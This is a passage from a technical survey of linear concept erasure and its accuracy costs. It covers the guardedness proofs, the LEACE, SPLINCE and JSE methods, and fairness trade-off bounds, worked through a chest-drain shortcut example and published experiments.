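
**Zero covariance is equivalent to equal averages.** The definition of covariance gives Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). Since p(1 − p) is positive, the covariance is zero exactly when μ₁ = μ₀.

**Equal averages imply guardedness.** If the groups' average representations μ₁ and μ₀ are equal, a linear predictor's average prediction is the same constant in both groups, since b + w·μ₁ = b + w·μ₀. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. A predictor that always outputs that constant therefore does at least as well as the linear one.

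**Guardedness implies zero covariance.** Suppose c = Cov(x, z) is not zero. Start from the best constant under squared error, which is p, and add a small linear term εc·(x − μ), where μ is the overall average of x. The expected squared error becomes

Var(z) − 2ε|c|² + ε²Var(c·x).

For small positive ε this is less than Var(z), the error of the best constant, so a linear predictor beats it and guardedness fails. (Belrose and colleagues prove this step for cross-entropy, which takes longer.)

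The covariance of Px with z is Pc, so by the result above, P guards z exactly when Pc = 0, meaning that c lies in the kernel of P. This condition does not restrict the range of P, the subspace where the edited points land.

### LEACE

Mean projection, R-LACE and SAL all use orthogonal projections because these move each point the shortest distance to the chosen subspace. But guardedness does not determine which subspace to project onto, and choosing a different one can keep the data closer to their original values.

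In an example from Belrose and colleagues, x1 and z are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x2 = x1 + z. Only x2 covaries with z, so the perpendicular projection sets x2 to zero, and the mean squared change is 2. Replacing x2 with x1 also removes z, but the mean squared change is only 1, because x1 is a good guess at what x2 would be without z.

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) finds the best such replacement in general:

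r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ)

Reading the subtracted term from right to left gives the procedure.

- **Whiten.** Subtracting μ centres the data, and multiplying by W, the inverse square root of the features' covariance matrix Σ, whitens it.
- **Project.** Π is the perpendicular projection onto the direction Wc, which is where c points after whitening. It picks out the part of the whitened vector that varies with z.
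- **Unwhiten.** W⁺ reverses the whitening and returns this part to the original units, ready for subtraction from x.

If z has more than two values, c becomes a matrix with one column per value and Π projects onto all the columns together. For a two-valued z the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

LEACE changes x as little as possible, which can be shown one output coordinate at a time. Each output coordinate must be a linear function of x that is uncorrelated with z, and it should be as close as possible to the original coordinate. In whitened coordinates, the covariance between two linear functions is the dot product of their weights, so uncorrelated functions have perpendicular weights, and a perpendicular projection finds the closest function. LEACE uses this projection to minimize the change in every coordinate. It therefore also minimizes any weighted total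 of the squared changes, so the answer does not depend on the units of the features.

LEACE's smaller change to the representation matters most when the rest of the network stays frozen. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL.

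Retraining the head can remove the advantage of one projection over another. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that two projections with the same kernel lead to identical predictions once a linear head is refitted without regularization (a penalty on large weights). An invertible linear map connects the two sets of edited features, so a new head can undo the difference. The projection's range still matters if the head stays fixed or is trained with a penalty.

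LEACE can also be numerically unstable because an oblique projection can lengthen vectors. In some layers, the values grew until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues solved this by mixing LEACE with the perpendicular projection. The mixture still guards z because both matrices map c to zero.

On the biographies, LEACE reduced accuracy on profession from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in correct recognition of a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the head raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Evidently, a head trained on data in which profession and gender are correlated can recover part of the old behaviour from features edited by LEACE.

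All five methods need a sample of representations with labels for z. They compare as follows when z has two values.

| Method | What else it needs | Dimensions deleted | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | Nothing | 1 | Linear guardedness |
| INLP | A new classifier each round and a stopping rule | One per round, often dozens | Only that the last classifier failed |
| R-LACE | Adversarial training and a choice of k | k; 1 was enough in the tests above | Linear guardedness for squared error; otherwise tested by experiment |
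| SAL | A choice of k | 1, if the features are centred | Linear guardedness if k covers every direction that covaries with z |
| LEACE | The covariance matrix of x | 1 | Linear guardedness with the smallest mean squared change |

LEACE removes at most m − 1 dimensions to erase an attribute with m values. It erased 18 parts of speech from BERT by deleting 17 dimensions. After INLP had deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, a classifier could still predict part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

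### The two-feature example after erasure

For the two-feature data, c is (0.8, 1). Mean projection, SAL and LEACE all delete this direction, and so does R-LACE with squared error. Only one score survives, because only one combination of the two features has zero covariance with z:

x1 − 0.8x2

Mean projection turns each point into this score times (0.61, −0.49), and LEACE turns it into the same score times (0.79, −0.26). LEACE moves the points less, with a mean squared change of 1.96 compared with 2.03 for mean projection, but a refitted head makes the same predictions from either result.

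| Classifier | Aligned groups | Conflicting groups | Average, 90% agreement | Decorrelated test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 99.4% | 89.9% | 98.5% | 94.7% |
| After erasure | 62.3% | 99.8% | 66.0% | 81.0% |
| x1 alone | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Erasure made the classifier worse on the measures it was supposed to improve. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90% to 62%, and accuracy on the decorrelated test set fell from 95% to 81%.

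The deleted direction mixed the shortcut with the label. Patients with and without a drain differ on x2, which records the drain, and also on x1, because most patients with a drain have a collapsed lung. Guardedness requires the surviving score to have the same average in both groups. The part of the score that comes from y averages 0.8 when z is +1 and −0.8 when z is −1, so the only way to cancel the difference is to subtract 0.8z.

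The classifier therefore still uses the drain, but with the sign reversed, so a drain now counts as evidence against a collapsed lung. This helps in the conflicting groups, where the score lies 1.8 units on the correct side of zero. In the aligned groups, which include every treated patient with a collapsed lung, the margin shrinks to 0.2, less than the noise of 0.64.

How much this lowers accuracy depends on the noise. If the noise in each feature had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, accuracy in the aligned groups would be 94%. Low noise may be why erasure lowers accuracy only slightly in some experiments, even when y and z are strongly correlated.

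Knowing z for every new example would not solve the problem. Belrose and colleagues derive a version of LEACE for this case that subtracts the part of each feature that z predicts linearly. In the example, it turns x1 into x1 − 0.8z and x2 into pure noise. Accuracy in the aligned groups rises only to 66%, because the method still equalizes the group averages over the whole population.

The surviving score also separates the values of z among examples with the same label. When y is +1, the score averages 0.2 with a drain and 1.8 without one. He and colleagues illustrate the same geometry, in which the two groups of z have equal means after global erasure, but z is still ordered within each label and the labels overlap where the two aligned groups meet.

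Among examples with the same label, the groups of z differ on average only along x2. Deleting that direction would leave x1, the classifier in the last row of the table. Task-conditional LEACE targets these within-label differences. Holstege and colleagues introduce SPLINCE, which instead keeps the global kernel and uses the range to protect the covariance with y.

### Where the guarantee stops

Linear guardedness concerns expected loss, so a linear score can satisfy it and still rank or classify examples by z better than chance. In the two-feature example, guessing z from the sign of the surviving score is right 56% of the time. The two groups have the same average score, but their distributions have different shapes. He et al. make the same point about AUROC, which measures ranking. A nonlinear classifier can exploit these differences in shape further.

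The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute P. On those data, a fully trained linear probe will have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so this result provides no evidence about new patients. Jin and colleagues measured the difference between those data and new data using artificial examples in which one of 1,024 independent features determined z. They estimated the direction from a sample, removed that direction, and trained a new probe on fresh examples.

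| Examples used to estimate the direction | AUROC of a new probe for z |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 |
| True direction known | 0.499 |

Every feature adds some error to the estimated difference of means. With d independent features of unit variance and groups of n₁ and n₀ examples, the expected squared length of the error is about d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀). The true difference in this experiment has a squared length of about 2.5. With 100 examples, the expected squared length of the error is about 41, so the deleted direction is mostly noise, while with 8,000 examples it falls to about 0.5.

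Jin and colleagues found the same pattern with LEACE on the hand photographs. A new probe's AUROC was 0.876 when they fitted LEACE to 100 examples and 0.647 with 6,000. Better estimates of Σ would not close this gap, because the deleted direction depends only on c, and Σ affects only where LEACE puts the edited points.

By the same formula, the precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Few of the Dunedin X-rays show a tube, so the direction estimated from the whole collection is only about as precise as one estimated from 5,300 X-rays split evenly between the two groups.

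Finally, several linear outputs together can reveal z even when none of them does alone. Citing work by Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell on "log-linear guardedness", Belrose and colleagues note that a second classifier can recover z from the class probabilities of a multiclass logistic regression.

A model's output probabilities can reveal z even when its features linearly guard z. For example, let a feature s be 0 when z is −1, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when z is +1. The mean of s is zero in both groups, so s linearly guards z. Now let a three-class model assign its classes the scores s, 0 and −s and convert them to probabilities with a softmax. The middle class gets a probability of 0.33 when s is 0 and 0.24 when s is +1 or −1, so a second classifier can recover z perfectly by thresholding this probability.

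"Null It Out" (INLP) and "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" (R-LACE) therefore advise feeding the edited features only to a linear classifier, such as the last layer of a network. If a hospital system then passes that layer's probabilities for several diagnoses to another model, the guarantee no longer applies.

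## How much accuracy removal must cost

In the two-feature example, erasing the nuisance attribute cut average accuracy from 98.5% to 66.0%. A loss like that could come from the method or from the goal itself. Researchers in algorithmic fairness had already studied how much loss is unavoidable, because predictions that are independent of gender or race meet the same condition as global invariance. They derived lower limits on the loss that hold for every method, so an engineer can attribute only the loss above the limit to the method.

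### A floor under the error rate

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the simplest limit in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Let a be the share of examples with a positive label when z = +1, and b the share when z = −1. If a classifier's predictions are independent of z, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least |a − b|.

1. Within a group, the error rate is at least the difference between the share of positive labels and the share of positive predictions. If 90% of a group is positive and the classifier calls 50% positive, it is wrong on at least 40%.
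2. Global invariance means that the share of positive predictions, r, is the same in both groups. The two error rates are therefore at least |a − r| and |b − r|, and these add up to at least |a − b| wherever r lies.

The proof makes no assumption about the features, the network or the amount of data.

In the two-feature example, the label rates in the two groups are 0.9 and 0.1, so the groups' error rates sum to at least 0.8. Because the groups are equally large, the average error is at least 40% and accuracy is at most 60%.

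The classifier scored 66% after linear erasure because linear guardedness equalizes the average features but not the predictions. It still predicts a collapsed lung for 56% of patients with a drain and 44% of those without. Zhao and Gordon also cover this case, by subtracting the gap between the two prediction rates from |a − b|. That leaves 0.68, which limits accuracy to 66%, so no classifier with the same gap in its predictions could have done noticeably better on the correlated data.

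The same arithmetic explains why linear erasure reduces accuracy only slightly when the features have little noise. At a noise level of 0.1, average accuracy after erasure would still be about 95%. But the classifier would predict a collapsed lung for 85% of patients with a drain and 15% of those without. Anyone who saw only its predictions could correctly guess whether a patient had a drain 85% of the time, even though the features are linearly guarded.

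The floor applies to the sum of the two groups' error rates, so a classifier can divide its errors between them very unevenly. In the Dunedin X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others, so the error rates must sum to at least 77%. A classifier able to recognize pneumothorax perfectly could meet the condition by making all its errors on the 7% of images that show a tube. It would be right on 94% of the X-rays overall but on only 23% of those with a tube.

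### Telling the floor from the method

Zhao and Gordon also trained networks on US census records, with an income of at least $50,000 as y and gender as z. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had that income, a difference of 0.197. They trained the network to prevent an adversary from predicting gender from its last hidden layer. The floor in the table is 0.197 minus the gap in prediction rates.

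| Weight on the adversary | Gap in prediction rates | Floor for the summed error | Measured summed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 |

A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and added only 0.020 to the summed error, although the floor rose by 0.157. The ordinary network's error was already far above its floor, so the floor could rise without raising the error by the same amount. Adding the floor to an existing classifier's error can therefore overestimate the error after removal.

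Raising the weight from 5 to 50 barely reduced the gap but added another 0.065 to the error. The floor rose by 0.004, so nearly all of that increase was avoidable.

### The best a globally invariant representation can do

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, measured the cost in information instead of errors. They assume that y and z each have two values and that the input determines both exactly. A representation that contains no information about z can then contain at most

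H(y) − |a − b| · H(z)

of information about y, where H is entropy. In the two-feature example, with the noise removed to fit the assumption, H(y) and H(z) are one bit each, so 0.2 bits of the original one bit survive.

A representation with three values, "yes", "no" and "undecided", reaches this limit in the example:

- Every conflicting example gets its correct label: "yes" for a collapsed lung without a drain, "no" for a drain without a collapsed lung.
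- One in nine aligned examples, chosen at random, also gets its correct label.
- The other aligned examples get "undecided".

The split is then the same for patients with and without a drain: 10% are "yes", 10% are "no" and 80% are "undecided". The representation therefore contains no information about whether a patient has a drain. A head that guesses on the undecided cases is right 60% of the time, which is the maximum accuracy the error bound allows.

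Like linear erasure, this ideal representation fails on the aligned cases. It classifies only 56% of them correctly, compared with all of the conflicting ones. Computing it also requires z, because it discards evidence from aligned examples, which can't be identified without z. A representation computed from the lung alone could meet the global condition only by discarding all its information about y.

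### What changes on a decorrelated test set

If y and z are independent in the test population, the two label rates are equal and the floor is zero. Removing the shortcut can then raise accuracy, as it does in the example when the classifier uses x1 alone. Veitch and colleagues also start by expecting that removing a predictor's dependence on a spurious correlation will help when the correlation shifts.

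A classifier built to be invariant on the correlated data keeps its distortions on new data. The three-valued representation would score 78% on the decorrelated test set, and a short calculation shows that no classifier can do better there if its predictions are exactly independent of z on the training population. The x1 classifier scores 97.7% because its predictions are not independent of z on that population.

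An engineer can get this gain by reweighting the data before requiring global invariance, or by requiring invariance within each label. Neither requirement conflicts with accuracy in the way the error bound describes. A perfect classifier satisfies within-label invariance whatever the label rates, because it makes the same prediction for every example with the same label. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) note in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that a perfect classifier can also satisfy accuracy parity, which requires only equal error rates in the two groups.

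Removal can reduce accuracy even when the theoretical lower bound on the reduction is zero. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) found that, in linear regression, removing a spurious feature can raise the error even when the feature is independent of the label in both the training and test data. The feature is related to the other inputs, so it can help a model estimate weights that a limited training set leaves undetermined. They also found that removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. On celebrity photographs, a model became less robust to earrings after they removed hair colour.

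### Why the two kinds of guardedness conflict

As noted earlier, a representation that keeps a linear signal for y cannot be linearly guarded both globally and within each label if y and z are associated. He and colleagues trace this conflict to the law of total covariance, which splits the covariance of x and z into a part within labels and a part between them:

Cov(x, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(t₁ − t₀)(m₁ − m₀)

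Here q is the share of examples with a positive label. Subscripts 1 and 0 mark positive and negative labels. Among examples with a given label, c is the covariance of x with z, t is the average z, and m is the average x.

In the two-feature example, this gives

(0.8, 1) = (0, 0.36) + (0.8, 0.64).

The within-label part, (0, 0.36), points along x2. Global erasure deletes the sum of the two parts, and most of that sum comes from the label.

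Suppose a representation is guarded in both ways. Global guardedness makes the left side zero, and within-label guardedness makes c₀ and c₁ zero, so the last term must also be zero. Since q(1 − q) is positive, and t₁ differs from t₀ because y and z are associated, m₁ must equal m₀. The average features are then the same for both labels, so the representation has lost its linear signal for y.

In the example, the score that remains after erasure, x1 − 0.8x2, meets the global condition only because its between-label covariance with z (0.288) cancels its within-label covariance with z (−0.288).

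A better algorithm cannot avoid this, since the proof does not depend on how the eraser works. He and colleagues also prove a version for full independence: when y and z are associated, a score that is independent of z both overall and within each label is also independent of y. The three-valued representation is consistent with this result because it depends on z within a label. Among patients with a collapsed lung, its value is "yes" for everyone without a drain but for only one in nine of those with one.

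When y and z are not associated, the conflict disappears, but one condition still does not imply the other. For example, if y and z are independent coin flips and a feature records only whether they match, the feature alone gives no information about z, but together with y it determines z.

### Estimating the cost in advance

He et al. derive an estimate of how much global erasure will lower the AUROC for y. The estimate needs only measurements on the original features, so an engineer can compute it before erasing anything.

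AUROC compares the scores of positive and negative examples in pairs. Global erasure affects pairs that share a value of z differently from pairs that don't. Suppose positives score d higher than negatives on average in both z groups. Guardedness requires the two groups to have the same average score, but the proportion of positives is a − b higher in the z = +1 group. That group's scores must therefore shift down by (a − b)d relative to the other group's.

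This shift moves everyone in a group by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking within each group. Across groups, the gap between a positive with a drain and a negative without one shrinks from d to (1 − a + b)d. The gap between a positive without a drain and a negative with one grows by the same amount. When drains are positively correlated with the disease, pairs whose gap shrinks are always more common than pairs whose gap grows.

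| Pair in the two-feature example | Share of pairs | AUROC before erasure | AUROC after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive with a drain, negative without | 81% | 1.000 | 0.671 |
| Same drain status | 18% | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| Positive without a drain, negative with one | 1% | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.999 | 0.731 |

To quantify the argument, He and colleagues assume that scores are normally distributed with equal variance in all four combinations of y and z.

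1. Train a linear head for y on the original features and measure its AUROC separately within each z group.
2. Convert each AUROC into a separation in standard deviations, Δ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. Compute the shift that guardedness will force, bΔ₀ − aΔ₁, where Δ₁ is the separation for z = +1 and Δ₀ for z = −1.
4. Add the shift to Δ₁ for pairs with a z = +1 positive, and subtract it from Δ₀ for the opposite pairs. Dividing by √2 and applying Φ gives the predicted AUROCs.
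5. Weight the predicted changes by how common each kind of pair is.

In the two-feature example, the estimated loss on cross-group pairs is 0.24 and the true loss is 0.27. The estimate is slightly low because it assumes that erasure preserves the separation within groups, but here erasure also replaces the original score with a noisier one.

He and colleagues tested the estimate on CelebA, which contains 202,599 celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They chose 100 ordered pairs of attributes in advance, with one attribute as y and the other as z, and kept the 85 pairs that had enough images in every combination. They extracted features with four pretrained image models and used LEACE for the erasure.

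| Way of predicting the cross-group loss | Average error in AUROC | R² across the 85 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Advance estimate | 0.0027–0.0033 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Same formula, with separations measured after erasure | 0.0018–0.0029 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Regression on the difference in label rates alone | 0.014 | 0.41–0.53 |

R² is the share of the variation between pairs that a prediction accounts for, and the ranges cover the four models. The actual loss on cross-group pairs averaged only 0.011 to 0.014, because most attribute pairs were weakly associated. Among the most strongly associated third, it was 0.031 to 0.039. A few strong pairs probably contribute much of the high R², so the test is weaker evidence of how precise the estimate is when the expected loss is tiny.

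Cross-group pairs accounted for 76% to 80% of the total loss, as the argument implies. Their share was under half in the third with the weakest association and about 80% in the third with the strongest.

The estimate applies only to linear heads. A small neural network trained on the same erased features lost just 0.0006 to 0.0017 on cross-group pairs, since it could recover information about y that linear erasure had left in nonlinear form. A nonlinear probe could recover information about z in the same way.

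With few examples per feature, sampling error causes erasure to only partly equalize the groups on new data, so the real loss is smaller than the estimate. On the Dunedin X-rays, for example, the estimate was 0.146 and the measured cross-group loss was 0.128.

The test photographs had the same correlations as the training photographs, so the measured loss in accuracy includes whatever accuracy the shortcut had contributed. An engineer can use the estimate to plan for the loss on a population like the training data, but not to predict accuracy after the correlations change.

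### Paying for partial removal

Complete removal is one end of a range, and the last part of the removal can be the most expensive. Zhao and colleagues work out the whole range for numerical y and z. They measure what remains of each attribute by the share of its variance that the best predictor can explain from the representation. If the correlation between y and z is ρ and the representation may explain a share α of the variance of z, then the share it can explain of y is at most

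(ρ√α + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)))²

for α up to ρ². With a correlation of 0.8, as in the two-feature example, the limits are:

| Share of z still explained | Largest share of y explained |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 30% | 88% |
| 64% | 100% |

Allowing the representation to explain 1% of the variance of z lets it explain ten more percentage points of the variance of y. The proof assumes that the input determines both attributes, though a more general version allows noise. The limit is attainable when the features are normally distributed; otherwise the true limit may be lower. If the representation explains none of the variance of z, the average of z does not change with the representation, but z can still depend on it in other ways.

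For two-valued attributes, Zhao and colleagues locate the two ends of the trade-off but not the exact curve between them. One end is the limit for complete removal given earlier. At the other end, a representation that keeps everything about y must contain at least as much information about z as y itself does, which is 0.53 bits in the two-feature example. Every point on the straight line between the ends can be reached by using one end's representation for a random share of the examples and the other's for the rest, so any representation that does worse than this line can be improved.

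They applied this test to the census data and found all four of their trained representations suboptimal. An adversarially trained network retained 0.202 bits about income and 0.068 about gender, while in theory a representation with no information about gender could retain 0.628 bits about income. That comparison is probably too harsh, because it assumes the census attributes determine income exactly, and part of the shortfall must come from the data.

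Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2022), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, compute a curve from the data actually available. They look for an encoder that maximizes

(1 − λ) · (dependence on y) − λ · (dependence on z)

and trace the curve by varying λ from 0, where only the label counts, towards 1, where only removal does. Adversarial training pursues a similar objective by gradient steps that may never settle. Sadeghi and colleagues instead choose the encoder and the measure of dependence so that the problem has an exact solution.

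Their encoder is a kernel method: each output is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples, which allows very flexible nonlinear functions. They measure dependence by the squared covariances between each output and functions of the attribute. The objective is then quadratic in the weights, and the best weights u solve an eigenvalue problem,

[(1 − λ)A − λB]u = τCu.

The matrix A measures how strongly each direction varies with y, B measures the same for z, and C sets the scale. The eigenvalue τ is the amount a direction adds to the objective, so the encoder keeps the directions with positive τ. As λ grows, fewer directions have a positive τ, so the representation has fewer dimensions.

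Sadeghi and colleagues prove that this solution is optimal for their objective, and that the estimate from n examples approaches the true optimum at a rate of about 1/√n. The curve does not limit all methods, because their measure detects every kind of dependence on z only if the outputs are close to normally distributed. Without that assumption, it detects only differences in the outputs' averages. For a two-valued z, finding no such difference amounts to linear guardedness of the new representation.

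The kernel encoder generally gave higher accuracy than adversarial training for the same dependence on z, both on census records (predicting employment without age) and on CelebA (predicting high cheekbones without gender and age). On CelebA, a simpler version with a linear measure of dependence did just as well. Adversarial training varied widely between runs on the census data. Deleting the age column from the Washington State census records before training made the trade-off slightly worse, which fits the earlier observation that a method needs access to z to cancel it.

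*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures the trade-off for a stronger nonlinear eraser as erasure proceeds. Erasure need not degrade everything in the representation. In an artificial test in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), one hidden variable was made steadily more dependent on z while two others stayed independent of it. As that dependence grew, the first variable became gradually harder to recover after nonlinear erasure, but the other two remained almost perfectly recoverable.

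### Keeping the most information is a different goal

Some erasers are meant for representations that will serve many later tasks, so their designers have no particular y to protect. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, ask how much information about the original representation x can survive in an erased version x′ that is fully independent of z. They assume that x takes finitely many values, that no value occurs in more than one z group, and that the eraser sees x but not z. Their limit is

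I(x; x′) ≤ H(x | z),

where I is mutual information. Because x determines z under these assumptions, H(x | z) equals H(x) − H(z). At best, then, perfect erasure of a two-valued attribute costs one bit or less.

An eraser can reach the limit if x takes different values in each group but with the same set of probabilities. Suppose x has four equally likely values, with 1 and 2 occurring only without a drain and 3 and 4 only with one. Mapping 1 and 3 to "A", and 2 and 4 to "B", removes all information about the drain and keeps one of the original two bits. When the probabilities differ between groups, perfect erasure is still possible, but this construction falls short of the limit. In that case, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues match the probabilities approximately, and for real embeddings they first have to estimate them from samples.

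A mapping can lose little information about x and still lose all information about the diagnosis. In the four-value example, let 1 and 3 be collapsed lungs and 2 and 4 healthy ones. The mapping above then preserves the diagnosis perfectly. Mapping 1 and 4 to "A", and 2 and 3 to "B", also hides the drain and keeps one bit about x, but "A" and "B" each contain as many collapsed lungs as healthy ones. Both mappings reach the limit, so choosing between them requires knowing y.

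## Projections that protect the target label

Global erasure damages a classifier because the direction it deletes, c = Cov(x, z), is partly a label direction. In the two-feature example, c is (0.8, 1), although the shortcut affects only x2.

Joint subspace estimation and task-conditional LEACE protect the target label through their choice of kernel, the subspace that the projection removes. SPLINCE keeps the kernel of global erasure and changes the range, the subspace where the edited points land, but changing the range matters much less than changing the kernel.

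### Estimating both sets of directions together

A classifier trained to predict z will use features of the label y whenever they help. If most of the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, horns are evidence of grass, so deleting the "grass" direction also deletes some information about horns. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) try to prevent this in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* by looking for the directions of y and z at the same time. Their method, joint subspace estimation (JSE), assumes that y and z occupy perpendicular linear subspaces of x.

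1. Fit two logistic regressions together, one for y and one for z, with the constraint that their weight vectors are perpendicular.
2. Delete the y direction from the features and fit the pair again. Repeat until no direction for y is left. The latest z direction then has no label features to borrow.
3. Delete that z direction from the original features and start again from step 1. Stop when no direction for z is left.

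Under the stopping rule, a direction counts as a z direction only if it predicts z better than always guessing the more common value, and better than it predicts y. INLP uses only the first condition, so it keeps deleting label features as long as they help predict z.

In the two-feature data, with squared error in place of the logistic loss, the best perpendicular pair of directions is x1 for the label y and x2 for the nuisance attribute z. JSE deletes x2 because it predicts z correctly 97.7% of the time and y 88% of the time. Since x1 predicts y 97.7% of the time and z 88% of the time, JSE stops before deleting it, whereas INLP deletes x1 too.

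This success depends on the two features being perpendicular. If the network's lung feature included some of the tube feature, so that the first coordinate was x1 + 0.5x2 instead of x1, the best perpendicular pair would no longer match the true features. The score left after removal would be x1 + 0.25x2, and accuracy in the conflicting groups would be 93%, only slightly better than the 90% before any removal. Holstege and colleagues argue that a high-dimensional representation has enough dimensions to find perpendicular directions that are still informative, even when the true subspaces are not perpendicular. That is plausible for a network with hundreds of features, but nobody can check it directly on real data.

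Holstege and colleagues tested JSE on Waterbirds, on CelebA with hair colour as y and sex as z, and on sentence pairs from MultiNLI. For the sentence pairs, y was whether the first sentence contradicts the second, and z was whether the second ended in two exclamation marks. They varied the correlation between y and z in the training data and measured worst-group accuracy on test data without that correlation. JSE outperformed INLP, R-LACE and LEACE on both image datasets, especially when the correlation was strong, but only matched R-LACE and LEACE on MultiNLI. They suspect that training the language model BERT on the sentence task had mixed the two attributes in its features.

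The errors on the bird photographs resemble those in the two-feature example. After INLP, LEACE or R-LACE, the classifier did much worse on the common combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on the rare ones. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction showed that, after INLP, one network classified a waterbird as a landbird because of the water around it, so the background had become evidence for the opposite label, as the drain did.

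Holstege and colleagues ran another experiment to isolate the damage that erasure does to the label. They trained BERT only on sentence pairs without the exclamation marks, so it could not learn the shortcut, and removing the shortcut should change nothing. They then fitted each eraser on data that did contain the marks and applied it to this network. Only JSE left accuracy intact. The other methods reduced accuracy more as the correlation between the marks and the label in their fitting data rose.

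JSE does not guarantee linear guardedness, either globally or within labels. Its accuracy on the image datasets also fell somewhat as the correlation grew, which Holstege and colleagues attribute to estimation noise.

### SPLINCE

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters wanted to keep the guarantee. Their method was called SPLICE in the June 2025 preprint and became SPLINCE in the published version, short for "Simultaneous Projection for LINear concept removal and Covariance prEservation". Let g = Cov(x, y) be the covariance of the features with the label. SPLINCE is the projection P that changes x as little as possible while satisfying two constraints:

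- Pc = 0, the condition for global linear guardedness.
- Pg = g, so that every feature keeps its original covariance with the label.

LEACE imposes only the constraint on c. The solution with both is

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

for centred features, where W whitens the features and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The columns of U span everything perpendicular to Wc. The columns of V span Wg together with every direction perpendicular to both Wc and Wg. The matrix in the middle therefore deletes Wc, as LEACE does, but slides each point parallel to Wc until it lands in a subspace that contains Wg.

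When y and z each have two values, the formula reduces to something easier to read. Let ẑ and ŷ be the least-squares predictions of z and y from the features, each minus its average. Let e be the part of ẑ that ŷ does not explain, meaning what is left after regressing ẑ on ŷ. Then

- LEACE: r(x) = x − c · ẑ / Var(ẑ)
- SPLINCE: r(x) = x − c · e / Var(e)

LEACE and SPLINCE both move each point along the direction c. LEACE moves it in proportion to how strongly its features indicate the nuisance attribute. SPLINCE moves it in proportion to e, which measures how strongly the features indicate that attribute beyond what the label y already implies. Because e is uncorrelated with y, subtracting a multiple of e from a feature cannot change that feature's covariance with y.

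Protecting the target label requires a larger change to the features than LEACE makes. If ρ is the correlation between ŷ and ẑ, the variance of e is 1 − ρ² times the variance of ẑ, so the mean squared change is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of LEACE. The change is a third larger at a correlation of 0.5 and about 50 times as large at 0.99. If g and c are parallel, no projection can satisfy both constraints. The two methods coincide only if g and c are perpendicular after whitening, which being perpendicular in the original features does not guarantee.

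In the two-feature example ρ is 0.89. The mean squared change is 9.7, compared with 1.96 for LEACE. SPLINCE turns each point into

(x1 − 0.8x2) · (2.78, 2.22),

while LEACE turns it into the same score times (0.79, −0.26). The score x1 − 0.8x2 has a covariance of only 0.36 with y, so SPLINCE has to multiply it by 2.78 to restore the covariance of 1 that x1 had originally. This also multiplies the noise by 2.78, as well as the dependence on the drain. Among patients with a collapsed lung, the first coordinate now averages 0.56 with a drain and 5.0 without one. Accuracy stays at 62.3% in the aligned groups and 99.8% in the conflicting ones.

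### Why the range seldom matters

This outcome follows from the theorem by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters mentioned earlier. Projections with the same kernel give identical predictions once the engineer refits a linear head without penalizing large weights.

Let A and B be the two projections. The difference between x and Ax lies in the kernel of A, which is also the kernel of B, so B maps it to zero and BAx = Bx. By the same argument, ABx = Ax. Each set of features can therefore be computed from the other by a linear map, so both allow the same linear scores. If the training loss has a single best solution, as it normally does for linear and logistic regression, training a head on either set gives the same solution.

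The theorem means that no choice of range can repair the damage described in the earlier sections. After global erasure, a head can use only scores that are uncorrelated with z, whichever eraser was applied. Preserving the features' covariance with y keeps a label signal in them, but it does not make the label easier to distinguish from the noise.

Results on chest X-rays from Dunedin confirm this. He and colleagues added SPLINCE to their comparison after the main experiment and found that linear classifiers retrained after SPLINCE had AUROCs within 0.009 of those retrained after LEACE. The classifiers were trained with a penalty, so the theorem did not guarantee identical results.

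#### Penalized heads

A penalty on large weights makes the scale of the features matter. In the two-feature example, the vector that multiplies the surviving score is about four times as long under SPLINCE as under LEACE. A head can therefore make the same predictions with weights about a quarter as large, which makes a penalty on squared weights 18 times smaller. SPLINCE thus protects the label signal from being shrunk by the penalty.

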